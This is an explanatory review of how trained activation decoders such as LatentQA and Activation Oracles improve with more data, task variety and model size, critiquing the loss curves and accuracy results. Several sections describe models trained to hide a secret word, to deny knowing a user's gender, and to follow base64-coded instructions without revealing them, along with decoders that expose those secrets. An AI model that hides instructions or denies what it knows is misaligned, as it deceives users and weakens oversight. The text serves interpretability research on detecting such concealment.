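# How trained activation decoders improve with more data, more kinds of task and larger models

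## What an activation decoder is and what can be scaled

An activation decoder is a language model trained to take another language model's internal activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers build them because a model's output does not always show what the model has represented. For instance, a chatbot trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it may still have a trace of the word in its activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) named the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and trained a decoder for it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained general-purpose decoders on several kinds of task and tested them on problems very different from those in their training.

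Both groups found that decoders improve with scale. Pan and colleagues contrast their method with the study of neurons and circuits, which gets harder as models grow. The AI company Anthropic wrote in its account of the Activation Oracle work that "further scaling AO training could yield predictable improvements". The meaning of this claim depends on which quantity grows and which score improves.

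### From a text to an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector for each token, called an activation. In a model with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), this vector is several thousand numbers long. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes these vectors as a shared channel called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the activation at layer 18 is the token's initial vector plus the updates from every layer up to that point. Part of each update comes from attention, the component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last word of a film review can hold information about the whole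 review.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the subject model, the model under study, has registered that review as favourable. In the procedure of Karvonen and colleagues she runs the subject model on the review and copies out the activations at, say, three token positions in layer 18. She then writes a prompt for the decoder, consisting of the layer number, three placeholder tokens (plain question marks in practice) and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The decoder processes this prompt in the usual way up to the end of its second layer. There the program adds one copied vector to the decoder's own activation at each placeholder:

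h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the decoder's activation at the i-th placeholder, vᵢ is the vector copied from the subject model, and the double bars denote length. The formula keeps the copied vector's direction but rescales it to the length of the activation it is added to. For example, a vector of length 50 is rescaled to length 10 before it is added to an activation of length 10. The decoder's remaining layers then run as usual, and it generates the answer "Yes" without the text of the review ever appearing in its prompt.

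Other designs insert activations differently. Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of the subject model and write them into layer 0 of the decoder, replacing what was there. Karvonen and colleagues switched to addition because, with replacement, activations at the placeholder positions grew during training to 20 times their normal length at layer 0 and 100,000 times at layer 1. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a separately trained module converts one activation into a series of artificial input tokens.

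### What training changes

The decoder is usually a copy of the subject model, although the two can belong to different model families (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). Training the decoder improves on the earlier Patchscopes method, which inserts activations into an ordinary language model, because such a model has never had to work with inserted activations. Most developers fine-tune the copy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Switching off the added weights turns the decoder back into the subject model, which lets Karvonen and colleagues use the same original weights for both roles during training.

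Each training example consists of some activations, a question and a correct answer. In one example from Pan and colleagues, the assistant is told to be a pirate and then asked what colour the sky is. It replies "It be blue, matey", and the decoder must learn to answer "Like a pirate" when asked how the assistant will speak. For part of the data, they withhold the activations over the instruction and supply only those over the question about the sky. The decoder then cannot copy the word "pirate" from its original position and has to rely on whatever information attention carried forward to the later positions.

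Training lowers the decoder's loss on the correct answer. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the decoder assigns to each token of the answer, averaged over the tokens. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one assigned 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. An average loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 per token.

### Four quantities that can grow

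Data volume is the number of training examples or the number of tokens in them. Task diversity is the number of different kinds of task. The other two quantities are the sizes of the decoder and the subject model, both measured in parameters.

In most experiments at least two of these grow at once. Karvonen and colleagues' full training set has about a million examples: 64,000 of system prompt question answering (SPQA), which concerns the standing instructions given to a chatbot; 336,000 yes-or-no questions built from existing classification datasets; and 600,000 of context prediction, in which the decoder must produce the tokens before or after the place where the activations came from. Adding them in that order takes the training set from 64,000 examples to 400,000 and then to a million. The paper acknowledges that a better score could therefore come from more kinds of task or from more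 examples. More examples also mean more updates to the decoder's weights, unless the experimenter makes fewer passes through the data, so training tends to get longer too.

If the decoder begins as a copy of the subject model, moving from an 8-billion-parameter subject to a 70-billion-parameter one enlarges the decoder by the same amount. If results improve, the larger decoder may be better at turning vectors into sentences or may know more about the world, or the larger subject may represent the relevant facts more clearly. Separating these explanations requires a decoder that accepts activations from a model other than the one it was copied from. The conversion module in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* makes this possible.

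Task diversity is the hardest of the four to count. Karvonen and colleagues draw their yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on topics such as sentiment, verb tense and the truth of statements. These could count as one kind of task because the questions share a form, or as seven because they come from different datasets. Pan and colleagues divide their data into goals, personas and questions about supplied information, but Karvonen and colleagues treat all of it as a single ingredient, SPQA. The number of examples is also an uneven measure of data volume, since a yes-or-no answer trains the decoder on about one token and a context prediction can train it on many. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the number of tokens at 50 million per run.

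### Loss, accuracy and unfamiliar tasks

Test loss is the training penalty computed on examples the decoder has not seen. Pan and colleagues compute it on questions about 500 new instructions, after removing any that also occur in the training set. Accuracy on held-out questions is the share of correct answers to new questions of the kinds used in training. Accuracy on out-of-distribution tasks is the share of correct answers on tasks unlike any in the training data. The secret-word task is out-of-distribution because Karvonen and colleagues train the decoder only on activations from the original model, then ask it to name a word that a modified version of the model learned through further training.

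Loss and accuracy can change by very different amounts. For example, a decoder might answer a yes-or-no question by giving whichever answer it assigns the higher probability. If the right answer is "yes" and training raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.90, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but accuracy does not change because the decoder was already right. Raising the probability from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss only from 0.71 to 0.67, yet it turns a wrong answer into a right one. On open-ended questions, learning the phrasing typical of the reference answers also lowers the loss, even if the decoder extracts nothing more from the activations.

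Both effects occur in practice. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, replacing a decoder of 4 billion parameters with one of 8 billion lowers the loss from 1.639 to 1.563. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close an answer's meaning is to the reference, barely changes, from 0.369 to 0.368, while the overlap in words rises slightly. Bauer and colleagues tested the original Activation Oracle on detecting sycophancy, a model's tendency to bend its answer towards the user's opinion. Accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because the decoder often answered "No" whatever the question. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sycophantic case above a random ordinary one, was 0.83. Reporting only accuracy would have missed most of what this decoder could do, and would have made a later version that merely stopped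 favouring "No" look like a large advance.

The step to unfamiliar tasks is even less certain. Bauer and colleagues warn that "loss graphs going down does not always translate to capability", and they single out context prediction, where loss falls very regularly with more training but the decoder may only be learning the surface statistics of text. There is reason for the same caution with ordinary language models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a clean linear trend from the training loss in only 39 per cent of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, that loss does correspond to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same while model size and other settings change. If the same condition applies to decoders, test loss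 is a better guide when an experimenter enlarges the model than when she adds a new kind of task, which changes the data.

A correct answer is also less informative if the decoder reached it by text inversion, which means reconstructing the subject model's input text from its activations and reasoning from that text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives an example in which the passage just before a model changes course mentions modular arithmetic. A decoder that answers "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic" may have recovered the words in the passage but nothing about the uncertainty.

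### The scaling curve

A scaling curve plots one of these scores against one of the four quantities. For losses, researchers commonly describe the curve with a power law that levels off at a floor:

L(N) = E + A · N^(−b)

L is the test loss and N is the quantity that grows, for example the number of training examples. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large N became. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and the exponent b sets how quickly the gap closes as N grows. With invented values of E = 0.8, A = 3 and b = 0.25, a decoder trained on 10,000 examples has a loss of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10. Training on sixteen times as many examples halves the gap, which lowers the loss to 0.95. Another sixteenfold increase halves the gap again and lowers the loss only to 0.875, because each further reduction of the same size takes far more data than the one before.

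The floor depends on the whole set-up, not only on the data. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, gives the widely used version with two variables, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is here the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and α and β are the two exponents. If an experimenter varies only the data, the term for model size stays constant and can't be separated from E. The curve may therefore flatten at a lower loss for a large decoder than for a small one. The formula also assumes that model size and data do not interact, which an experimenter can check only by varying both. Finally, the formula needs a quantity with a natural scale. Doubling the number of examples has a clear meaning, but the meaning of going from one kind of task to two depends heavily on the second task.

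The curve is simple, but fitting it is harder than it looks. The table compares the invented curve above with another that has no floor, roughly L = 1.79 · N^(−0.053).

| Training examples | Loss, floor at 0.8 | Loss, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 160,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2.56 million | 0.875 | 0.82 |
| 41 million | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Measurements at the first two sizes were not enough to distinguish the curves, even though one predicts steady improvement and the other predicts little further improvement. A third measurement would help, but the formula has three unknowns, so fitting it would use all three points and leave none to test whether the formula is right. Curves can be hard to distinguish even with much more data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed an artificial set of measurements and found two curves whose fitting errors were both within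 1 per cent of the lowest possible. When extended to 300 times the range of the measurements, the two curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Scaling studies of ordinary language models often have a few dozen points to fit, whereas Pan and colleagues' curves for decoders are based on three amounts of data and four model sizes.

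## LatentQA: a quarter, half and all of the data, on models from 1 to 70 billion parameters

Pan and colleagues ran the first scaling experiments on trained activation decoders. In one, they trained the decoder on a quarter, half or all of their data. In the other, they used all the data and enlarged the subject model and the decoder together, using versions of Llama-3 (Meta's open-weight model family) with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Test loss fell in both experiments, and they concluded that their method "will straightforwardly improve with scale". The direction of the effect is plausible, but it is much harder to say how far the improvement would continue, or how much of it comes from the decoder reading activations better.

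### The 16,732 items

Each item begins with what Pan and colleagues call a control, a message that gives the subject model an instruction or information before the rest of the conversation. More than half of the dataset, 8,703 items, is extractive question answering, where the control supplies a fact or a story. The rest consists of 4,670 goals (for example, to use alliteration in the next sentence) and 3,359 personas.

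The researchers wrote a first list of controls by hand, asked OpenAI's o1-preview model for more, and removed duplicates and near-duplicates. o1-preview then turned each control into a short dialogue. The user's message had to give the assistant an opening to follow the control, but could not mention the control itself. For example, one control asks for a touch of triumphant hubris. The user says he is hesitant about setting ambitious goals, and the assistant replies that it surpassed its own last goal without breaking a sweat. o1-preview also wrote questions and answers about each dialogue. Some questions ask for a description of the assistant's behaviour, and others ask what the control would imply in a new situation.

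The prompts for goals request five questions of each sort. If every control had ten questions, the whole dataset would hold about 167,000 question-answer pairs, but Pan and colleagues give its size only as 16,732 "points". Karvonen and colleagues, who reused the data as SPQA, list 64,000 examples. The dataset's size depends on the unit counted, which affects the calculation below of how often the decoder saw each example.

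The assistant's replies in these dialogues come from o1-preview, because it followed the controls more reliably than the subject model did. This helps the size experiment, since Llama models of every size can read the same text. It also means the reference answers describe the behavior the control specified, whether or not the subject model would have produced it. A model with 1 billion parameters might lose track of the hubris by the time it reaches the user's message, but the decoder would still have to answer as if the model had followed the instruction.

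The 500 test controls come from the same procedure and are split roughly evenly among the three types, so personas make up about a third of the test set but only a fifth of the training data. Otherwise the two sets are closely alike, and the same model wrote the answers in both. A lower test loss therefore shows better performance on new instructions of familiar kinds. Barez and colleagues list how well the learned mapping from activations to text generalises among the method's open technical problems, and these loss curves do not measure that.

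### The size of the improvement

Pan and colleagues plot test loss over the course of training but give no table of final losses. The loss axis is labelled from 1.00 to 1.10 in the data experiment and from 0.9 to 1.3 in the model size experiment. These ranges give only a rough idea of the differences in loss, because they are the scales of the plots and not the end points of the curves.

A separate experiment in LatentQA gives an exact figure for the test loss. To choose which layer to read from and which to write to, it compared decoders trained on the full dataset with 25 combinations of layers, recording the lowest test loss of each. The best combination, reading from layer 15 and writing to layer 0, reached 1.013. The caption calls this number a perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, but the accompanying text calls it a loss. The text must be right, because a perplexity of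 1.013 would mean a loss of 0.013 and almost perfect prediction. The model was almost certainly the 8-billion-parameter one, which has 32 layers and was used for the main results. That model's curve for the full dataset should therefore reach a minimum near 1.01.

A loss of 1.01 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.36 for each token of the correct answer, and a loss of 1.10 to 0.33. The losses labelled in the data experiment span about three percentage points of probability per token. The size experiment spans a wider range, from 0.27 at a loss of 1.3 to 0.41 at a loss of 0.9, but it increases parameters seventyfold, whereas the data experiment increases data fourfold.

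### What changes along with the amount of data

To make the smaller training sets, Pan and colleagues sampled a quarter or half of the controls within each type. The quarter-size set has about 1,170 goals, 840 personas and 2,180 extractive items. This method keeps the proportions of the three types constant, but it removes whole controls together with all of their questions. The decoder therefore trains on fewer examples and fewer different instructions, and either could be the reason for any increase in loss.

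An experiment could separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied instructions by keeping every instruction but only a quarter of the questions about each. If the decoder still did nearly as well as on the full set, the benefit in the original experiment would have come mainly from new instructions. A developer would want to know this before paying for more data, because ten more questions about an existing dialogue are cheaper to produce than ten new dialogues.

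Repetition complicates the comparison further. Pan and colleagues trained with 128 examples per step, and the labels on the horizontal axis run to 9,000 steps, or about 1.15 million examples. They do not give the number of passes through the data. Assuming ten question-answer pairs per control and runs of equal length, the decoder would have seen each pair about 7 times with the full dataset, 14 times with half and 28 times with a quarter. The exact counts depend on these assumptions, but in runs of equal length the decoder always sees each pair four times as often with a quarter of the data as with all of it.

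A decoder that sees the same answers 28 times may begin to memorise them, and its test loss can then start to rise. If it does, the gap between the curves at the end of training exaggerates the value of extra data, because the run with less data would have produced a better decoder if stopped earlier. Comparing the lowest points of the curves is fairer, and LatentQA compares layers this way. Stopping each run after the same number of passes would cause the opposite problem of too little training, because the decoder trained on a quarter of the data would receive only a quarter as many updates as the one trained on all of it.

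### Three points and three unknowns

Even with clean measurements, three dataset sizes cannot show what shape the curve has. A power law with floor E and exponent b passes exactly through any three losses as long as the second improvement is smaller than the first. The calculation is short when each dataset is twice as large as the one before. Let d₁ be the drop in loss from a quarter to half of the data and d₂ the drop from half to all of it. According to the formula, every further doubling shrinks the drop by the same ratio r:

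r = d₂ / d₁ = 2^(−b)

E = L(all) − d₂ · r / (1 − r)

The second line subtracts the sum of all future drops from the current loss. For example, suppose the losses are 1.080, 1.040 and 1.010, which are invented but lie within the range of the published plot. The drops are 0.040 and 0.030, so r is 0.75, b is 0.42 and the floor E is 0.92. The curve was guaranteed to fit these three losses perfectly.

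The next table keeps the first and last losses at 1.080 and 1.010 and moves the middle one by 0.004 in either direction.

| Loss on half the data | Exponent b | Floor E | Predicted loss on one-sixteenth of the data | Predicted loss on sixteen times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.036 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| 1.040 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 1.044 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

In the top row, the decoder has already made most of the progress that more data can bring, while in the bottom row it has made very little of it. If the middle loss were 1.045, the two drops would be equal and the formula would have no floor.

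A difference of 0.004 could easily be chance. Training on another random quarter of the controls, or on the same examples in another order, would change the loss slightly, and Pan and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show by how much. Every decoder answers the same 500 test controls, so an unusually hard test set would raise all the losses and have little effect on the differences between them, but chance variation in training can change those differences.

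More measurements with small amounts of data would have helped a great deal in choosing between the three curves in the table. Their predictions differ by 0.12 for a decoder trained on one-sixteenth of the data, around 1,050 controls, which the developers already had. At sixteen times the data, the predictions differ by about 0.09, and testing them would take more than a quarter of a million controls.

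The size experiment has four points, which leaves one to check the formula after fitting it to the other three. But the four models differ in more than their number of parameters.

### Better reading or better writing

A decoder can lower its loss by learning how such answers are phrased. The training loss counts only the answer's tokens, as *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports for its own retrained version, and many of those tokens have little to do with the activations. In the hubris dialogue, one question is how the model will express itself about past difficulties. The reference answer begins "The model should recount these past experiences with a flair of superiority". A good language model could guess most of the words up to "with" from the question and the style of the other answers, but it would need information about the control to guess "a flair of superiority".

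Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, of which 16 are predictable in this way and 4 depend on the control. A small decoder has an average loss of 0.8 on the first group and 3.0 on the second, which gives 1.24 overall. A larger decoder writes more fluently, which lowers the loss on the predictable tokens to 0.6, but it extracts no more information from the activations, so the loss on the other 4 stays at 3.0. Its overall loss is 1.08. On a plot, this improvement of 0.16 would look the same as an improvement in reading the activations.

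The remedy is a baseline without activations. For each model size, the experimenter trains a second decoder on the same questions and answers but removes the activations, or replaces them with activations from an unrelated conversation. The quantity of interest is then the difference between the two losses:

gain(N) = L_without(N) − L_with(N)

If the gain grows with N, larger models get more from the activations. If both losses fall by the same amount, the scaling curve reflects better language modelling and would look much the same for a decoder that never received activations. The data experiment needs this baseline too, because more examples also teach the decoder more about o1-preview's phrasing.

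Pan and colleagues report no such baseline. They compare their decoder with other methods on accuracy tasks, but give no comparison for the loss curves. Li and colleagues later ran a related control on one of those tasks, which asks for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. An ordinary Llama model that received the text in place of the activations scored 0.64, the same as the trained decoder. The task therefore requires nothing beyond the text, but this control does not measure how much of an answer follows from the question alone, since the model could still read the text.

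The comparison of layers gives indirect evidence that the decoder uses information from the activations. The worst of the 25 combinations, with a loss of 1.564, reads from layer 0, where the model has hardly begun to process the text, and writes to layer 30, where the decoder has almost no layers left. A decoder can learn to ignore unhelpful activations, so one with no activations would probably do no better than this. If so, the activations lower the loss at 8 billion parameters by at least 0.55, far more than the full range of losses in the data plot. The comparison covers only one model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models extract more information.

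### One layer for every model

Pan and colleagues say they used layer 15 for all their experiments, which also complicates the size experiment because that layer sits at a different relative depth in each model. It is roughly in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter Llama has only 16 layers, so layer 15 is its last, counting from zero. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers, so layer 15 is less than a fifth of the way through.

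In the LatentQA paper's results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the write layer fixed at 0, the loss changes with the read layer as follows.

| Layer read, out of 32 | Lowest test loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 |
| 7 | 1.114 |
| 15 | 1.013 |
| 22 | 1.039 |
| 30 | 1.067 |

Reading near the end is worse by about 0.05, and reading about a fifth of the way through is worse by 0.10. If the other models behave similarly, layer 15 was a poor choice for both the smallest and the largest. Underrating the smallest model would exaggerate the benefit of size, while underrating the largest would understate it. If the layer were chosen separately for each model, the ranking of the four might well stay the same, but the gaps between them, which any extrapolation relies on, would probably change.

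### Identifying hidden personas

The version of the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 adds an accuracy test at three of the four model sizes. The researchers instruct the subject model to pretend to be a famous person or character and give it ordinary requests from a public set of instructions. The decoder receives activations only from the user's part of the conversation and answers questions such as what the assistant's persona is. GPT-4 then uses these answers to choose one name from a list of 25. The easy list mixes fictional characters, scientists and political figures. The hard list has only scientists, and the decoder must name the persona's most famous discovery. None of the personas appear in the training data.

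| Model size (subject and decoder) | Easy list, % correct | Hard list, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30 | 12 |
| 3 billion | 96 | 88 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 92 |

Pan and colleagues take these figures as confirmation that lower loss leads to real gains on a task. But nearly all of the gain comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each list has 25 personas, so one persona counts for four percentage points, and the gain from 3 to 8 billion is only one more persona on each list. If the 25 scientists were a random sample, a score of 22 out of 25 would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 70 and 96 per cent, and a score of 23 with about 75 to 98 per cent. The two lists are also not independent, because all seven scientists on the easy list are on the hard one.

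Scores on this test can barely improve above 3 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the decoder identifies every persona on the easy list and misses only two on the hard list. The table omits the 70-billion-parameter model, but its scores could have added little. GPT-4, given the full conversation including the assistant's replies, came within 3 points of the decoder on the easy list and within 19 on the hard one.

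The smallest model's scores are also hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues do not specify which attempt the table refers to. When GPT-4 chooses the wrong name, the researchers run the decoder on another conversation and let GPT-4 try again with the additional answers, using up to five conversations. Random guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time on the first attempt, but at least once in five attempts about 18 per cent of the time. If the table counts success within five attempts, the model's 12 per cent on the hard list is no better than chance. Its 30 per cent on the easy list equals 7.5 personas out of 25, which suggests an average over several runs.

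The sharp rise between 1 and 3 billion parameters therefore has several possible causes. The small subject model may fail to keep up the persona, or its last layer may hold little information about the persona. The small decoder may also lack the knowledge to connect a scientist with a discovery, even if it reads the activations correctly. The result establishes only that the complete system works poorly at 1 billion parameters and well at 3 billion.

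Results from another family of models suggest that size is not the only factor. With Gemma-3, Google's 4-billion-parameter model, the same method identified 90 per cent of the easy personas and 80 per cent of the hard ones. Both scores are lower than those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The differences are only about two personas, but that is more than the difference between the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

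### Attempts to repeat the work

Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the method. Li and colleagues retrained the decoder with the original code and default settings and describe their results as consistent with the published ones. Their average on the six kinds of factual question was 64 per cent, compared with about 70 in the original. LatentQA was also a planned comparison in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), but the paper reports that the released code and trained decoder did not reproduce the method, and it gives no score. The successful retraining is the stronger evidence, and it supports the basic method. Neither attempt tested the scaling results. Li and colleagues trained only models of 8 billion parameters, citing the cost, and left to future work the question of whether larger ones give more faithful descriptions.

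The data experiment was tested even less than the size experiment. Pan and colleagues did not run the persona test on the decoders trained on a quarter or half of the data, so the only evidence for collecting more data is test loss, measured on questions from the same source. They also suspect that their data "may lack diversity", because it contains only three types of control. All of their training sets contain the same three types.

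## Activation Oracles: adding kinds of training task

Pan and colleagues wrote that their data might lack diversity. A year later, Karvonen and colleagues added two more kinds of task to those data, yes-or-no classification and context prediction. They trained a decoder at each stage and tested it on problems very different from its training data, including uncovering secrets that a subject model had been trained to keep. In ten of twelve comparisons, the decoder trained on all three kinds of task did best.

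These tests are much closer to practical use than a loss on held-out questions. However, each new kind of task also added hundreds of thousands of examples, and some scores changed just as much when the researchers varied the learning rate or the number of activations they supplied.

### The training mixture

The million examples in the full training set contain about 65 million tokens. The table gives one example of each kind of training task. The sentence about the committee is invented, and the activation in that row comes from the word "Thursday".

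| Kind of task | Examples | Subject model reads | Question to the decoder | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPQA | 64,000 | A chat in which the assistant has standing instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional |
| Classification | 336,000 | They played soccer yesterday | Is this statement in the present tense? | No |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The committee meets on Thursday to discuss the budget | Can you predict the next 3 tokens? | to discuss the |

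The classification questions come from seven existing datasets, with 48,000 examples from each. They cover the truth of statements, relations between things, the sentiment of film reviews, the gender of the person described, whether one sentence follows from another, the names a text mentions, and verb tense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 phrasings of each question, and the researchers kept the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers roughly equal.

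This part has far fewer texts than examples. *Reading Between the Layers*, a solo research project that reused the released data, lists 6,000 texts per dataset, or about 42,000 in total, with three questions about each text. Karvonen and colleagues reached their much larger number of examples by repeating the questions with activations from three layers, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the subject model's depth.

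Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Half of the text comes from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. Anthropic compares the task's role to that of pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from raw text. Context prediction also has much longer answers than classification. The paper's appendix gives their length as 1 to 50 tokens, which would make about 15 million answer tokens in all, compared with a third of a million for classification. The main text gives a maximum of 20 tokens, which would make about 6 million. Context prediction makes up only 60 per cent of the training examples, but on either figure it supplies most of the text that the decoder learns to produce.

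The number of activations per example also varied. In two-thirds of the classification examples, the researchers gave the decoder a single activation from near the end of the text, because activations from the whole text would often make text inversion possible. They also varied the position, because decoders trained on a fixed position generalised poorly. In half of the SPQA examples, they followed Pan and colleagues and supplied every activation from the chosen part of the conversation, and in the other half they supplied only one to three.

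Karvonen and colleagues did little to tune the proportions of the three tasks and report results for the first mixture they chose. By June 2026, Bauer and colleagues were calling this mixture the standard recipe, but they also criticized SPQA and the context prediction task.

### What grows at each step

The experiment compares four decoders for each subject model. The simplest is a copy of the subject model with no further training, as in Patchscopes. The other three differ in their training data. The last column of the table is calculated assuming one pass through the data in batches of 16, the size used for most of the models.

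| Decoder | Kinds of task | Examples | Updates to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPQA only | 1 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| SPQA + classification | 2 | 400,000 | 25,000 |
| Full mixture | 3 | 1,000,000 | 62,500 |

Training on the full mixture uses almost sixteen times as many examples and updates as training on SPQA alone. The four-step comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of new kinds of task from the effects of more data and longer training. To address part of this problem, Karvonen and colleagues ran a separate comparison on one model with the number of examples fixed at 400,000.

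Context prediction always comes last, so the curves show only what it adds for a decoder already trained on the other two tasks. If classification and context prediction teach partly the same skill, such as how to use an inserted vector at all, the gain from that skill will appear with whichever task comes first.

### Hidden words and invented people

Three of the tests use models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to keep secrets. One test, Taboo, is named after the party game and uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each version gives hints about one word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it, and the word doesn't appear in that version's training text. To test a decoder, Karvonen and colleagues tell the modified model to reveal its word, which it declines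 to do, and collect its activations on the text of that demand. They then ask the decoder, "What is the secret word in this text?" Almost any word could be the answer, so a decoder that guesses will score close to zero.

User Gender also uses Gemma-2-9B, modified through training to tailor its replies to a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

In Secret Side Constraint, the subject model is Llama-3.3-70B. The user's message comes with an extra instruction in base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. The model has learned to decode the instruction and follow it without revealing it. The activation decoder must state the instruction, and GPT-4.1 trims its answer to a short phrase before scoring. This secret is in the prompt, in coded form, whereas the Taboo word and the user's gender are only in the modified model's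 weights.

PersonaQA tests ordinary facts instead of secrets. Li and colleagues devised it, and Karvonen and colleagues built their own version because the original data are not public. It has 100 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The researchers shuffled these attributes among the people so that they can't be guessed from a name. Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice and cricket. The subject model learns the facts from 500 short biographies and interviews per person. It then reads only "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the decoder has to identify his favourite food from the activations.

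The last test uses an unmodified subject model and seven classification datasets that the decoder did not train on. The questions cover the language of a text, the topic of a news item, whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, whether a headline concerns Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China, and whether a historical figure was male. Each dataset supplies 250 examples, with three phrasings of the question for each.

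This test is the closest to the training data. Its questions have the same yes-or-no form as the classification tasks, and one training dataset already includes questions about whether a text is about a male person. Karvonen and colleagues say they expected decoders trained on classification to beat the SPQA-only decoder here. Because of this overlap, the gain from classification training is weak evidence that the decoders can read activations in general.

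### Ten of twelve comparisons

The decoder trained on the full mixture scored highest in ten of twelve comparisons and was within the margin of error of the best decoder in the other two. Eight of the comparisons come from running PersonaQA and the held-out classification sets on each of four subject models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5). The other four are the three secret-keeping tests and a repeat of Taboo on Qwen3-8B.

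If adding context prediction made no difference, the full mixture and the mixture without it would be equally likely to win each comparison. The full mixture would then win ten or more of the twelve by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

But the calculation treats the twelve results as independent, when they come from only four full-mixture decoders. The decoder trained on Gemma activations supplies four results, the decoders for Qwen and Llama supply three each, and the one for Claude supplies two. One unusually good or bad training run could therefore shift several results at once. The count is still evidence for the larger mixture, but weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would give.

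It also counts a gain of one point the same as a gain of twenty, though the gains vary widely in size between models and tests.

### Results by subject model

The next table shows percentage accuracy on the three original secret-keeping tests when the decoder receives activations from the whole prompt. The earlier methods are the best of those Cywiński and colleagues tried with access to the model's internals.

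| Test | Subject model | Earlier methods | SPQA only | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 4.4 | 21 |
| User Gender | Gemma-2-9B | close to SPQA only | 91 at the best learning rate | 97 |
| Secret Side Constraint | Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | close to 52 | 59 |

Karvonen and colleagues describe the SPQA-only decoder as already competitive on these tests, because its scores are within the standard error of the best earlier method on all three. On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the SPQA-only decoder did poorly on both Taboo and PersonaQA, and adding classification and especially context prediction helped a lot. They conclude that the value of more diverse training depends on the model and the task.

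The contrast is less clear for Taboo than for the other two tests. On Taboo, a decoder could be competitive by matching a method that found the word 4 per cent of the time. The added tasks raised the score almost fivefold from there on Gemma too. On User Gender, SPQA alone could reach 91 per cent, which left at most 9 points to gain. Some of the apparent difference between subject models may therefore come from differences between the tests.

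The Taboo result is also less precise than it looks, because it covers only 20 secret words and a decoder may identify some words easily and others never, however the prompt is worded. In the extreme case, where the outcome depends only on the word, an accuracy of 21 per cent would have a standard error of about 9 points. The rise from 4.4 per cent is probably real, since both decoders were tested on the same words, but its size could be quite different with another set.

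On PersonaQA, accuracy for the three open models rose from about 5 per cent with the untrained decoder to about 14 per cent with the full mixture. The untrained decoder did about as well as always giving the same answer, which would be right about 3 to 5 per cent of the time because many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people.

The highest score a decoder could reach is uncertain. The modified subject models have learned the facts about these people, since they answer more than 80 per cent of open questions correctly. But on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, their accuracy is only about 55 per cent, barely above guessing. The facts may not be present in any usable form while the model reads a name. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each detect one attribute, on a related dataset, and these reached only 25 per cent.

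Claude Haiku 3.5 differed from the open models. Its accuracy was about 35 per cent, far higher than theirs, but it was the same within error for all the training mixtures. Adding the other 936,000 examples to SPQA brought no measurable gain.

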